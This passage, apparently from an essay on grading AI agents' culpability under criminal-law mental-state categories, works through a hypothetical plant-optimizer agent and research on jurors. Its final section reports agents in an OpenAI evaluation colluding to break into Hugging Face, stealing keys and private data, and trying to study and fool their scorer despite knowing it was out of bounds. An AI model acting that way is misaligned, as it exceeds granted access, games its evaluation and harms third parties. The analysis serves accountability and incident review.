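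Some German lawyers criticise the reasoning in H.'s case. They argue that the court showed only that he accepted an extreme danger of death, not that he accepted a death. Every consciously negligent driver also knowingly creates a danger, so if accepting the danger were enough for intent, conscious negligence would no longer exist as a separate category.

One way to answer this is to ask what the person would have done if he had been certain of the harm. The German jurist Reinhard Frank proposed a test of this kind over a century ago. Applying it to people involves much guesswork, but applying it to the plant agent takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose two agents each choose between plan A, which carries a 0.30 risk of illness, and plan B, which carries none. One agent gives illness a weight of zero and the other a weight of 5 units.

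| Weight on illness | Score of plan A at 0.30 | Choice at 0.30 | Score of plan A if illness is certain | Choice if illness is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Plan A | 100 | Plan A |
| 5 | 98.5 | Plan A | 95 | Plan B |

The Code grades both agents as reckless, but Frank's test distinguishes them. The agent with a weight of 5 took a gamble that it would have refused if the illness had been certain. The indifferent optimizer would have gone ahead at any odds, so it accepted the illness itself. The BGH's own wording probably covers both, though, because an agent that forecasts a 30% chance of illness and includes it in its calculation isn't trusting that nobody will fall ill.

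If the BGH's test for killing applies to illness in the same way, the three versions of the indifferent optimizer come out as follows.

| Forecast | Model Penal Code | English law | German law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Knowledge | Jury may find intention | Intention |
| 0.30 | Recklessness | Recklessness | Conditional intent |
| 0.001 | Recklessness, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable | Recklessness, if taking the risk was unreasonable | Probably too remote for intention |

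The three systems differ most in the middle row, where the harm is a real possibility but far from certain. In that case, the indifferent optimizer is reckless under Ohio or English law but acts intentionally under German law.

### What AI writers mean by "reckless"

People who write about AI may well call an agent like this "reckless". Mukherjee and Chang also use that word, along with "negligence", for single-minded objectives. It fits well in everyday English, where it means going ahead without caring about the danger, because the plant agent doesn't care.

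Under the Code, however, a person who is practically certain that his conduct will cause harm acts knowingly rather than recklessly, whatever his attitude toward the harm. Calling the plant agent reckless when it puts the probability of harm at 0.99 therefore understates its grade. If the residents died, a reckless killing would generally be manslaughter and a knowing one murder, though the Code also treats some reckless killings as murder when they show extreme indifference.

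In an incident report, the everyday word is also about as vague as "accidental", since it could describe any of the payroll agents, whatever they predicted. Writers could avoid the confusion by adding what the agent predicted, or that it made no prediction.

The everyday meaning of "not caring" is closer to German intention than to American recklessness. Someone who says that an agent "didn't care who got hurt" is describing the attitude that the BGH found in H.

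### Does a good forecaster know too much?

If knowledge only requires a confident forecast, an agent that predicts well will knowingly cause a vast number of side effects. A logistics agent that sends out a fleet of lorries can be sure they will wear down the road, wake some light sleepers and take business from a rival firm. Calling all of this "knowing" conduct might make the grade so common that it no longer marks conduct as serious.

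Most of these side effects get no grade, because a grade applies to an element of an offence. Taking business from a rival is not a crime, however confidently the agent predicted it. Other side effects are harms that the victim has agreed to. Ashton mentions the pain of having a tooth pulled, which dentist and patient both foresee with certainty and neither wants. The patient's consent is why nobody thinks of the dentist as an attacker.

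Better forecasting also replaces middling probabilities with ones near 0 or 1. Suppose ten towns each have a plant like the one in the running example. A weak forecaster sees a 30% chance of illness in every town, while a perfect forecaster sees that three towns will fall ill and seven won't. If both are indifferent and run the dirty plan everywhere, the weak forecaster makes ten reckless choices. The perfect forecaster makes three knowing choices and seven that it correctly predicts will harm nobody. It therefore makes more knowing choices but fewer culpable ones, and all of its culpable choices make people ill.

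It also seems fair to give the three knowing choices a higher grade. The perfect forecaster had the information to identify the three towns and could have spared them by giving up nine units of output in total. The weak forecaster would have had to give up thirty to spare them.

The objection is stronger for harms that are certain only because an activity is large. An agent that schedules ambulances for a whole country can be sure that a few will have fatal crashes this year. This is the statistical knowledge Simons describes, and without some test of whether each journey was a reasonable risk, even a well-run ambulance service would be knowingly causing deaths. The Code's choice of evils defence might apply, since the journeys prevent more deaths than they cause. But the defence depends on what the actor believes about the harm he is avoiding, and an agent whose only objective is to shorten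 journey times may have no such belief.

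## Does it matter whether an agent aims at a harm or only accepts it?

Under the Model Penal Code, the plant agent caused the illness knowingly. An agent that ran the dirty plan in order to make people ill would have caused it purposely, which is the higher grade. Purpose could rank higher because an agent that aims at a harm deserves more blame, or because it is more dangerous.

The more blameworthy person is not always the more dangerous one. In *Reluctant Wrongdoing, Intentional Wrongdoing, and the Case for Revising Criminal Law's Mens Rea Hierarchy* (2025), the legal philosopher Gregory Antill describes a "cautious sadist" who would like to hurt people but never does, because he always wants even more to avoid punishment. A driver who wishes everybody well but speeds past schools whenever he is late is much more dangerous, though the sadist's character may be worse.

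### Double effect and the case for blaming purpose more

The oldest argument for treating a harm someone aims at as worse than one they only accept is the doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. A man who fights off an attacker may save himself and also kill the attacker. The doctrine holds that it matters morally whether he intended both results or only his own safety.

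The best-known modern illustration comes from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Many people think it is acceptable to switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill one bystander, but wrong to push a bystander in front of it. Either way one person dies, five live, and whoever acts knows this in advance. But the push saves the five only because the bystander's body stops the trolley, while the switch would save them even if the other track were empty.

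Philosophers still disagree about whether double effect determines what people may do. According to Antill, they agree much more widely that it is on the right track about how much to blame people, which is what matters for grades of culpability.

Michael Moore has long written about intention as a sign of blame. *Intention as a Marker of Moral Culpability and Legal Punishability* (Moore, 2011) discusses what intentions are and how to settle their content. The content matters in the trolley case, because the man who pushes the bystander needs only a heavy object on the rails. A sack of sand would do just as well, so he could claim that he never intended a death. Defenders of double effect need a rule that blocks that claim. Claire Finkelstein took the opposite side from Moore in a comment on his earlier work, *The Irrelevance of the Intended to Prima Facie Culpability* (Finkelstein, 1996).

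Kimberly Ferzan, an American criminal law scholar, argues more directly for the Code's order. In her view, a person who acts purposely aims at the wrong, while one who acts knowingly only tolerates it. A reckless person identifies with the wrong even less, because he isn't sure it will happen.

The plant case can put this argument into numbers. Suppose a law-abiding manager would give up as much as 500 units of output to avoid an outbreak of illness that was otherwise certain. An agent that gives the illness a weight of 5 falls short of him by 495 units. The indifferent optimizer falls short by 500, and a malicious agent that counts an outbreak as a gain of 5 units falls short by 505. The argument predicts this order, but each agent is only 5 units worse than the one before. Anyone who thinks malice is much worse than indifference must believe that counting illness as a gain matters in itself,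 as well as the distance from 500. The philosopher Thomas Nagel seems to have had this in mind when he compared aiming at evil to "swimming head on against the normative current".

### Harm as a regretted means

The argument from aiming at evil works best when the harm is an end. But purpose also covers harm used as a means, and people can hate the means they use.

Antill developed this objection in a Yale Law Journal note, *Fitting the Model Penal Code into a Reasons-Responsiveness Picture of Culpability* (2022). He tests the Code against a theory, held by many philosophers and criminal law scholars, on which blame depends on how well a person responds to reasons, especially those concerning other people's lives and welfare. P. F. Strawson gives the example of a shove, which hurts just as much whether the person is pushing you out of the way of a car, clearing his own path or trying to injure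 you. Your resentment would be very different in each case.

On this theory, Antill thinks, the Code often ranks people in the wrong order. His examples include a woman who kills an abusive partner because she sees no other way out, and a landlord who believes there is a 5% chance that his old fire alarm will lead to a tenant's death but doesn't replace it because of the expense. Under the Code, the woman is guilty of murder because she killed purposely, unless she has a defence or a mitigating excuse. The landlord is only reckless, so if a tenant dies he is probably guilty of manslaughter. But the woman may have placed a high value on her partner's life and had a very strong reason to kill, while the landlord risked a life to save money.

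This doesn't make the woman blameless. Antill is comparing how blameworthy the two people are, and he thinks a tolerable system of criminal law must not punish the less blameworthy person much more severely than the more blameworthy one.

### How much concern does a choice rule out?

The weight *w* in the plant agent's score makes the comparison more exact. It is zero in the plant case, but an investigator who knew only the two plans, the forecasts and the choice would have to infer *w*.

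The agent picks plan A whenever 0.98*w* is less than 3, which means any weight *w* below about 3.06. It would pick plan A whether it gave the illness a weight of 0, 1 or 3, so its choice puts an upper limit on its concern for the town but doesn't show that it has none.

The difference between a weight of 0 and a weight of 3 hardly affects blame, since both are far below the law-abiding manager's 500, but it does affect what the agent will do next. If the clean plan's yield rose from 97 to 97.1, an agent with a weight of 3 would switch to it. The indifferent optimizer, whose weight is 0, would keep running the dirty plan until the clean one yielded more than 100.

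The ceiling is always the gain from the harmful plan divided by the extra probability of harm, whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The ceilings therefore don't follow the order of the grades of culpability. Antill derives the same rule from Learned Hand's formula for negligence.

| Choice | Grade under the Code | Gain in output | Extra chance of illness | Highest weight the agent could give the illness |
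|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illness is a side effect | Knowledge | 3 | 0.98 | About 3 |
| Illness is a means, because sick residents leave more water for the plant | Purpose | 3 | 0.98 | About 3 |
| Illness is a means, and without it the plant would lose most of its output | Purpose | 60 | 0.98 | About 61 |
| Small saving at a small risk | Recklessness, if the risk is substantial and unjustifiable | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |

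The agent in the third row acts purposely, but its maximum possible concern for the town is twenty times that of the original plant agent. The last row, which resembles the landlord's choice, has both the lowest grade in the table and the lowest limit on how much the agent could care.

The ceiling is only an upper limit on the weight an agent gives the harm, so the agent in the third row might give the illness no weight at all. A strong reason for doing harm is compatible with concern about the harm but isn't evidence of it. To find out whether the agent gives the illness any weight, an investigator would have to vary the yields and see when it switches plans.

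### Can insufficient concern replace the grades?

If concern for others is what matters, the four grades seem unnecessary. *The Essence of Culpability*, a chapter of *Crime and Culpability* (Alexander, Ferzan and Morse, 2009), takes roughly this view, arguing that all culpability consists of insufficient concern for other people's legally protected interests. Ferzan had earlier given a qualified defence of the Code's approach.

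Kenneth Simons explains their scheme in *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?* (2010), a review of the book. The scheme keeps only recklessness, which it measures by how likely the person thinks the harm is and what reasons he has for risking it. Knowledge becomes recklessness in which the person thinks the harm is almost certain. Purpose becomes recklessness for an especially bad reason, because wanting somebody dead is normally one of the worst reasons there is.

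For the plant agent, Alexander and Ferzan's view would remove the awkward line at "practically certain". An agent that put the chance of illness at 0.94 would be very slightly less culpable than one that put it at 0.96, instead of a whole grade lower. They also think that results are irrelevant to blame, so the agent would be just as culpable on the one run in a hundred where nobody fell ill. But they don't count inadvertent negligence as culpable, however outrageous, so an agent that never forecast the illness would escape blame even if any decent forecasting system would have predicted it.

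Simons gives a good counterexample. Larry wants to kill a man and shoots him at point-blank range. Kim also wants to kill him, but she fires her only bullet from across the room to make it more exciting. Larry thinks his chance of killing the man is 99%, and Kim thinks hers is 30%. Simons doubts that Kim is much less culpable, and he seems right. Her aim seems to matter more to her culpability than her chance of success.

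Still, an aim may not be enough for blame either. Simons discusses a textbook puzzle in which a man gives an aunt he hates a plane ticket, hoping the plane will crash. The aunt is glad to have the ticket, and as far as the man knows, the plane is no more dangerous than any other. Simons thinks giving her the ticket might well be justifiable, however nasty the man's hopes are.

Kim wants the man dead, so her case supports the view that seeking harm as an end is specially blameworthy. It doesn't settle whether causing harm as a means, with regret, is worse than causing it with indifference.

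### Does intending a harm commit the agent to it?

A better defence of the Code on that point relies on the theory of intention in Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Bratman, a philosopher of action, argued that an intention is more than a strong desire or a belief about what will happen. The standard illustration is a donkey between two equally attractive bales of hay. A sensible donkey picks one and is then committed to that bale, although the other is just as attractive.

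Somebody who intends a result is committed to it, so they plan the steps towards it, rule out options that would conflict with it, and try again if it fails to happen. Somebody who only foresees the result does none of these things. As Foot said of the trolley driver who switches tracks, if the bystander survives, the driver doesn't "leap off and brain him with a crowbar". But somebody who pushed a bystander into the trolley's path to stop it would have to drag him back if he escaped.

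The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe argues that the commitments involved in aiming at a harm are part of how a person responds to reasons. On this view, a killer who aims at a death but regrets it is still worse in one respect than an indifferent killer, because she has organised her thinking around somebody's death.

Antill replies that this covers only half of what people would do. Suppose the trolley could also take a longer, less convenient route that would hurt nobody. The reluctant killer takes it, because she was using the death only as a last resort. The indifferent one stays on the direct route and runs the man over, because he sees no reason to put up with the inconvenience. If we judge people by what they would do in other circumstances, both kinds of circumstance should count.

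Antill seems right about reluctant killers, though many purposeful killers aren't reluctant. A professional assassin with plenty of other ways to make a living would both drag his victim back and ignore the detour.

The argument from commitment is also weaker for an agent like the one in the plant case. It recalculates its scores whenever something changes, so it isn't committed to an earlier plan and would pursue the illness only as long as the illness raised its score. Its blameworthiness, to the extent that the word applies, therefore depends on *w*. If *w* is zero, the agent is more blameworthy than a reluctant agent and less blameworthy than a malicious one, whether or not the illness is a means.

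### Which agent is more dangerous?

Bratman's account is more useful for predicting what an agent will do. If the plant needed residents to fall ill so that they would stop drawing water, the agent would time its releases for when people drink most. It wouldn't dilute the waste even if dilution were free, and if nobody fell ill it would release more. An optimizer indifferent to the illness would do none of this, because the illness makes no difference to its output.

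These signs would help an investigator who can't rerun the agent to test whether it would choose the same plan without the harm. But they can mislead when a safeguard affects output.

To see why, suppose that illness is certain under plan A and impossible under plan B, and that the agent can disable any safeguard but loses some output by doing so. The next table compares four agents. Two run the original plant, where the illness is a side effect, and two run the plant where residents' illness frees up water worth 4 units that can be used only under plan A.

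| Change | Indifferent (side effect, weight 0) | Needs the illness (weight 0) | Needs the illness but is reluctant (weight 2) | Malicious (side effect, weight −4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs A | Runs A | Runs A | Runs A |
| Free filters in every home prevent the illness | Runs A and leaves the filters alone | Disables the filters if that costs less than 3 units | Disables them if that costs less than 1 unit | Disables them if that costs less than 4 units |
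| A scrubber on the plant prevents the illness but takes 5 units off plan A | Bypasses the scrubber if that costs less than 3 units | Bypasses it if that costs less than 3 units | Bypasses it if that costs less than 1 unit | Bypasses it if that costs less than 7 units |
| A new harmless plan yields 99 units | Keeps running A | Keeps running A | Switches to the new plan | Keeps running A |

The filters protect the town at no cost to the plant. They work perfectly against the indifferent agent, which has nothing to gain from touching them because Plan A still yields 100. The other three agents would all give up something to put the residents back in danger. This difference is the strongest argument for treating purpose as more dangerous. Criminal law theorists usually make the argument by saying that a fence around the victim is enough to stop someone who was only taking the easiest path, but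 not someone who needs to reach the victim.

With the scrubber running, plan A yields 95, so the indifferent agent would do better with plan B, which yields 97. If it bypasses the scrubber, plan A yields 100 again. It will therefore sacrifice up to 3 units for the bypass, exactly as much as the agent that needs people to be ill, even though it isn't pursuing the illness.

The operators could fix this by crediting the agent for the 5 units it loses to the scrubber. Plan A would then score 100 with the scrubber on, and the indifferent agent would have no reason to bypass it. The credit wouldn't stop an agent that needs the residents to be ill. With the scrubber on, its plan A would yield only 91, because the residents would be well and using their water. The credit would raise that to 96, but the agent would still give up as many as 3 units for a bypass.

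The last row corresponds to the trolley's longer route. Only the reluctant agent gives up a unit of output to spare the town, although it acts purposely and the indifferent agent doesn't. Antill argues that the law pays too much attention to fences and too little to alternatives like the longer route. He says violence by women trapped in abusive marriages fell sharply in states that removed the legal barriers to divorce, while body cameras and review boards have had limited success with indifferent police officers. He admits that nobody has directly measured how many purposeful offenders are reluctant.

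An indifferent agent can come to pursue a harm, though. The first two agents in the table have the same objective and give the illness the same weight, and differ only in whether the plant can use the residents' water. If a new pipeline made that water available, the indifferent agent would begin to pursue the illness without any change to its code.

Malice is more dangerous when it is strong. A malicious agent with a weight of −4 would still run plan A if a harmless plan yielded 103, which none of the others would do. With a weight of only −0.1, it would choose differently from the indifferent agent only where it could do harm with almost no loss of score.

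### Where two lists of AI risks put the plant case

People who classify AI risks also have to decide how to treat harms that an agent expects but doesn't want. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that Peter Slattery and colleagues launched in 2024, collects risks from published documents and sorts them by cause, including intent. It labels a risk "intentional" if the risk comes from an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and "unintentional" if the outcome is unexpected. A third label covers risks whose source document doesn't make this clear.

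The test therefore depends on what the agent expected, not on what it wanted or needed. The plant agent put the probability of illness at 0.99, so the case would count as an intentional harm by an AI system. So would the version in which the plant needs people to be ill, and the version with a malicious agent. English law does something similar when jurors treat a foreseen side effect as intended.

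Expectation works less well as a test when the odds are low. A poor shot who fires at his enemy hoping to kill him acts purposely under the Code, even if his chance of success is one in fifty. If he succeeds, he wanted the death but hardly expected it, so on a literal reading it would be unintentional. The category also doesn't specify how likely a harm must be to count as expected, so it is unclear whether the plant agent's 0.30 forecast qualifies.

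*TASRA*, a taxonomy by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2023), sorts risks to society as a whole by who is accountable, based on whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they acted deliberately. One of its six types is wilful indifference, where the creators of an AI system knowingly allow widespread harm as a side effect of a goal such as profit. In another, the creators expect the system to have a large impact, but the impact is worse than they expected.

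An illness in one town is too small for the taxonomy, but the same plan running at thousands of plants might qualify. The case would then be wilful indifference if the company knew about the forecasts and carried on, and probably "worse than expected" if it did not know about them. The agent's forecast of 0.99 matters only if the people in charge read it or should have read it.

The MIT label records what someone expected, and Critch and Russell's types record how the humans behaved. An incident report could include both and still omit whether the agent needed people to fall ill, which determines whether free water filters would protect the town.

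## Can people reliably tell the grades apart?

A grade in an incident report is useful only if a second reviewer reading the same log would choose the same grade. The Model Penal Code's drafters assumed that ordinary jurors could apply the grades consistently to human defendants. Lawyers and psychologists have since tested that assumption, mostly on jury-eligible Americans.

The early results conflicted. In 1992, Laurence Severance, Jane Goodman and Elizabeth Loftus asked 46 students to rank versions of the same incident by how much punishment each deserved. The students reliably separated only the top and bottom grades, intent and negligence, and reading the legal definitions didn't help. Soon afterwards, the legal scholar Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley found that people assigned harsher punishments with each higher grade, much as the Code assumes. But unlike jurors, the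 subjects in both studies read every version of a story together.

### Punishing John

*Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) avoided that flaw. It used 30 stories, each three sentences long, about a man called John, whose actions cause anything from no damage to a death. In one, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash into them. Each story had five versions, one for each of the Code's four grades and one in which John is blameless, and only the middle sentence differed. Nine criminal law professors checked the stories and picked the intended grade 84% of the time.

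The team then recruited 1,326 people online for a series of experiments. In the main experiments, each person saw only one version of a given story. In the first experiment, 196 people rated how much John should be punished, from 0 to 9, without reading any definitions. Their ratings were highest when he acted purposely, much lower when he was negligent and lowest when he was blameless, whether the harm was trivial or fatal.

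Participants' ratings did not reliably separate knowledge from recklessness. The ratings for the two grades differed significantly in only six of the thirty stories, and in one of those six, John was punished more harshly when he was reckless than when he acted knowingly. Giving other groups the Code's definitions, either once at the start or on the screen throughout, did not help them separate the two grades.

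People might punish two grades alike because they can't tell them apart, or because they can and don't think the difference matters. To find out, the team asked another 201 people to match each story to a definition, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 78% of the time for purpose and 88% for blameless accidents, but only 50% for knowledge, 48% for negligence and 40% for recklessness. People seemed to confuse these last three grades, but even those who sorted at least three-quarters of the stories correctly didn't punish knowledge significantly more than recklessness.

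Shen and colleagues suggest that one reason people struggle to tell knowledge from recklessness is that the two differ only in how likely the offender thinks the harm is. The other neighbouring grades differ in kind, by whether the offender wants the harm or has noticed the risk.

The wording of the stories may also have affected the results. Some of the reckless versions said that John knew harm was likely "but simply doesn't care", while the knowing versions said only that he was almost certain of it. Readers may have punished John for not caring. If so, they were responding to an attitude that German law counts towards intention and the Code mostly leaves out.

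In the two stories where John killed somebody, people sorted the knowing and reckless versions correctly only about half the time. That confusion could matter a great deal to a defendant. In Colorado, where co-author Morris Hoffman was a judge, a knowing killing then carried a mandatory sentence of 16 to 48 years. A reckless killing carried two to six years, and the judge could give probation instead.

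### Does better wording help?

In three experiments with 1,613 new subjects, Ginther, Shen and colleagues (*The Language of Mens Rea*, 2014) tried to reduce the confusion by changing the wording. They first cut two terms from the definitions. The Code says that a reckless person "consciously disregards" a risk, and they cut that phrase because it might suggest that a knowing person doesn't. They also cut "unjustified", since John never had a good reason for what he did.

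With the simpler definitions, people recognised recklessness 47% of the time, up from 40%, and negligence 63% of the time, up from 48%. They got slightly worse at recognising blameless accidents.

Changing the stories helped more. In the stories where John was reckless, 42% of answers were "reckless" when he realised that harm was "very likely", compared with 70% when he realised there was "some risk". People also became better at recognising knowledge and negligence, although the team hadn't changed how it described either. Much of the confusion therefore seems to come from risks that are high but not certain. But under the Code, someone who realises that harm is very likely can still be reckless, so the experimenters made the grades easier to separate partly by removing the hard cases.

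Even with all these changes, people recognised recklessness only 59% of the time, and in about 70% of their mistakes they called it knowledge. Punishment ratings hardly changed. With the simpler definitions, they averaged 5.7 for purpose, 4.9 for knowledge, 4.8 for recklessness, 3.4 for negligence and 1.4 for blameless accidents. The clearer stories didn't widen the gap between knowledge and recklessness either.

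That is decent evidence that many people see the difference between knowledge and recklessness but give it little moral weight, at least when nobody has an excuse. It fits Alexander and Ferzan's proposal to treat knowledge as a kind of recklessness. But none of the stories involved a risk taken for a good reason, such as a surgeon's, which is where the two grades differ most sharply in law.

### Facts are easier than results

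All of these stories were about results, such as a crash or an injury. In *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), a team also led by Matthew Ginther asked about existing facts instead. In one story, John drives across the Mexican border with a bag of drugs in his car. In the knowing version, he has looked inside the bag. In the reckless version, his uncle, who mixes with drug dealers, pays him a hundred dollars to take the bag and tells him with a wink that it's just coffee.

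Across the team's nine stories, people recognised knowledge 81% of the time. In the reckless versions, which relied on hints like the wink, 40% chose recklessness, 30% negligence and 28% knowledge. The team counted all three answers as plausible because readers had to infer what John thought from evidence such as other people's behaviour.

The table compares how often people chose the intended grade in the three sets of stories. The 2018 team left out purpose because it rarely applies to existing facts.

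| Intended grade | Results, original wording | Results, simpler definitions | Existing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 78% | 81% | Not tested |
| Knowledge | 50% | 53% | 81% |
| Recklessness | 40% | 47% | 40% |
| Negligence | 48% | 63% | 53% |
| Blameless | 88% | 78% | 74% |

These percentages give a rough idea of how often two reviewers would agree. If each picked a grade at random in the proportions that people chose for the reckless versions of the nine stories about existing facts, they would agree about a third of the time (0.28² + 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.02² ≈ 0.33). For the knowing versions, they would agree about two-thirds of the time. Actual agreement would be somewhat higher if some stories were clearer than others.

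The 2018 team also found that people tend to treat recklessness as enough for punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. Many still voted to convict John when he was only reckless, even after reading that the law required knowledge for a conviction.

### Why people call bad side effects intentional

People make a different kind of error with the word "intentional". In an experiment that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, the chairman of a company hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants the profits, so the programme goes ahead. Most people said that he harmed the environment intentionally. When Knobe changed "harm" to "help" and kept the rest of the story the same, most people said that the chairman did not help the environment intentionally.

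The chairman is an indifferent optimizer in both stories. The environment plays no part in his plan, so the counterfactual test classifies the effect on it as a side effect both times. People's judgments, however, change depending on whether that side effect is bad.

Knobe takes this as evidence that moral judgment is part of how people apply the concept of intentional action. The philosopher Edouard Machery objects that Knobe hasn't separated what the concept means from other things that influence how people use it. Either way, a reviewer who asks whether an agent harmed a town "intentionally" will get an answer that partly reflects disapproval. If plan A had happened to cure an illness in the town, few people would say that the plant agent had cured it intentionally.

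In a 2012 study by Mueller, Solan and Darley, summarised by Ginther and colleagues, an employer sends a workman to do an emergency repair and the workman is electrocuted. The researchers varied how likely the employer thought the accident was, from 3% to 100%. Even at 3%, 35% of people said that the employer had acted intentionally.

People also assign higher grades of culpability when the harm is more severe. Robert Beattey and Mark Fondacaro gave people only the definition of purpose and asked whether various wrongdoers met it. According to Kuersten and Medaglia (2021), in *Neuroscience and the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Categories*, more than 60% wrongly said yes, and the mistake was more common when the harm was worse.

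### Looking for the difference in the brain

In 2017, a team led by the psychologist Iris Vilares, which included Shen's co-author Owen Jones, reported a more direct approach. They scanned the brains of 40 people as they played a smuggling game. On each of 125 turns, a player saw one to five suitcases, exactly one of which held contraband, and decided whether to carry a case past a checkpoint. The team called the situation knowing when there was only one suitcase, since the player could be certain it held contraband, and reckless when there were more. The player also saw ten tunnel exits, with guards at two, four, six or eight of them.

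The team trained a program on some of the scans and had it classify others as knowing or reckless. It was right 71% of the time for players who saw the guards before the suitcases, but 32.1% of the time for players who saw the suitcases first, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Jones and several colleagues argued that the 71% showed a real difference between two guilty minds, and so gave scientific support for punishing them differently. Kuersten and Medaglia disagree on several grounds:

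- The scans date from the moment when players saw the suitcases, but the law is concerned with a person's state of mind when he acts.
- Nobody asked the players how likely they thought it was that they had the contraband.
- A risk counts as reckless only if someone judges it unjustifiable, and a number of suitcases can't settle that.
- The players were weighing up a bet, so the program may have picked up signs of a decision rather than of knowledge.

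The last objection is the strongest because of the game's payoffs. A player gained 2,000 units of virtual money for getting contraband through, lost 4,000 if caught with it, lost 500 for carrying an empty case and lost 1,500 for refusing. With eight guards and one suitcase, carrying loses 2,800 on average, so it is better to refuse. If there are five suitcases instead, the average loss is only 960, so it is better to carry. Players who had already seen the guards could decide as soon as the suitcases appeared, but the others had to wait. That could explain why the program did well with only one of the two groups.

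Kuersten and Medaglia are less convincing when they suggest that the players may not have grasped the odds. They point out that the program could barely distinguish one suitcase from two, scoring 55%. But the scans may just have been too crude, because a player who saw only one suitcase could hardly miss that it held the contraband.

They argue more broadly that the Code defines its grades by what people want and believe, so behaviour is the natural evidence for whether those grades are distinct. Even a clean brain-scan result wouldn't show how much more blame the knowing smuggler deserves, because many mental states differ in the brain without differing in blameworthiness.

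### Would thinking about goals help?

*The Psychology and the Mens Rea of Purpose (and Goals)* (Creim and Burrow, 2025) reviews most of these experiments and concludes that people have some ability to tell the grades apart but make many mistakes, usually by choosing too high a grade. The paper proposes using psychologists' research on goals to help judges and jurors.

Psychologists often draw a person's goals as a tree, with a few broad goals at the top, smaller goals that serve them below, and actions at the bottom. For the plant agent, output is at the top and running plan A is underneath. Illness appears on the tree, as one of the smaller goals, only in the version where the plant needs residents to get sick so that they leave more water. This drawing would quickly show a reviewer why the two versions get different grades.

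Creim and Burrow note that psychologists reserve "purpose" for the top of the tree, while the Code also uses it for harm lower down that serves as a means. The tree is most useful for separating purpose from knowledge, which people already do fairly well when they know what John wanted. It helps less in separating knowledge from recklessness, because the harm may be missing from the tree in both cases.

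### Which line needs a number

Every wrongdoer in these experiments was human. People might be less willing to accept that an AI agent "knew" something, or more willing to decide that it "didn't care", and either tendency would change the grades they chose.

In one respect, though, Shen's stories resemble an AI incident more than a trial. Jurors have to infer whether a defendant was practically certain of a death, because no witness can testify to it. Shen's readers were told what John believed, and reviewers may be able to read an agent's beliefs in its log. Those readers still confused knowledge with recklessness, so a readable log won't solve the problem unless reviewers also have a rule for interpreting it.

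Reviewers most need a rule that sets a figure for "practically certain", such as the 0.95 suggested earlier. Without it, if an agent forecast illness at 0.93, one reviewer would probably call the agent knowing and another would call it reckless, and neither would be mistaken. Given the figure, they only have to compare it with the agent's forecast.

The other boundaries between grades need different rules. To separate purpose from knowledge, reviewers should use the counterfactual test rather than ask whether the harm was "intentional". To separate recklessness from negligence, the rule should define what counts as a prediction, for example a probability that the agent computed before it acted. No single probability of harm can be the minimum for recklessness, as the fertiliser and medicine versions of the plant case showed.

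Reviewers could also choose the grade before learning how much damage the agent did. They would need to know what harm the agent predicted and how likely it thought that harm was, but not how many people fell ill. This would guard against the tendency Beattey and Fondacaro found to choose a higher grade because the outcome was worse.

A written threshold makes reviewers consistent, but it doesn't make the line between grades morally important. The public seems to see little difference between harm caused knowingly and harm caused recklessly without an excuse. Reports should therefore print the forecast next to the grade, so that readers who would draw the line elsewhere can regrade the incident.

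## How would the 2026 Hugging Face break-in be graded?

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike the imaginary plant agent, whose log gives its forecast of harm as a number, these agents left written reasoning, so anyone grading them has to work from that.

Two detailed accounts of the break-in came out on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. The other account is a technical report from OpenAI, which was running the agents. The break-in has since led to a lawsuit and a bill, but reviewers can work out the grades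 without either.

### The task and the break-in

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a collection of 898 tasks, to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions said an agent would fail if it used any other approach.

Some of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness didn't let anyone reach the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI found 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

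OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its filters against cyberattacks switched off.

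Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face and took control of parts of the systems that run its service. By OpenAI's count, they ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle users' datasets. They collected passwords and keys, copied private data, including a file from a user's account, and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's code, but it never took effect.

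### What the agents were after

The agents had quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into anything. According to Wijk and colleagues, they thought this wouldn't help because they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would read the record of their work and fail them if they got the flag improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions.

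The investigators had an AI model tag the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, so at least 86 had both interests. When it picked one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and the solutions or records for about 30. The two accounts therefore differ mostly over which motive mattered more.

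The agents broke in to study a scorer that they feared would read their records, but OpenAI had no such scorer. An agent could have passed by handing in the flag it had calculated. The break-in was therefore pointless, but that doesn't change its grade, just as a burglar who breaks into a house to steal a painting still enters on purpose even if the owner sold the painting last week.

### What they wrote about limits and harm

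Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often knew they were out of bounds. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

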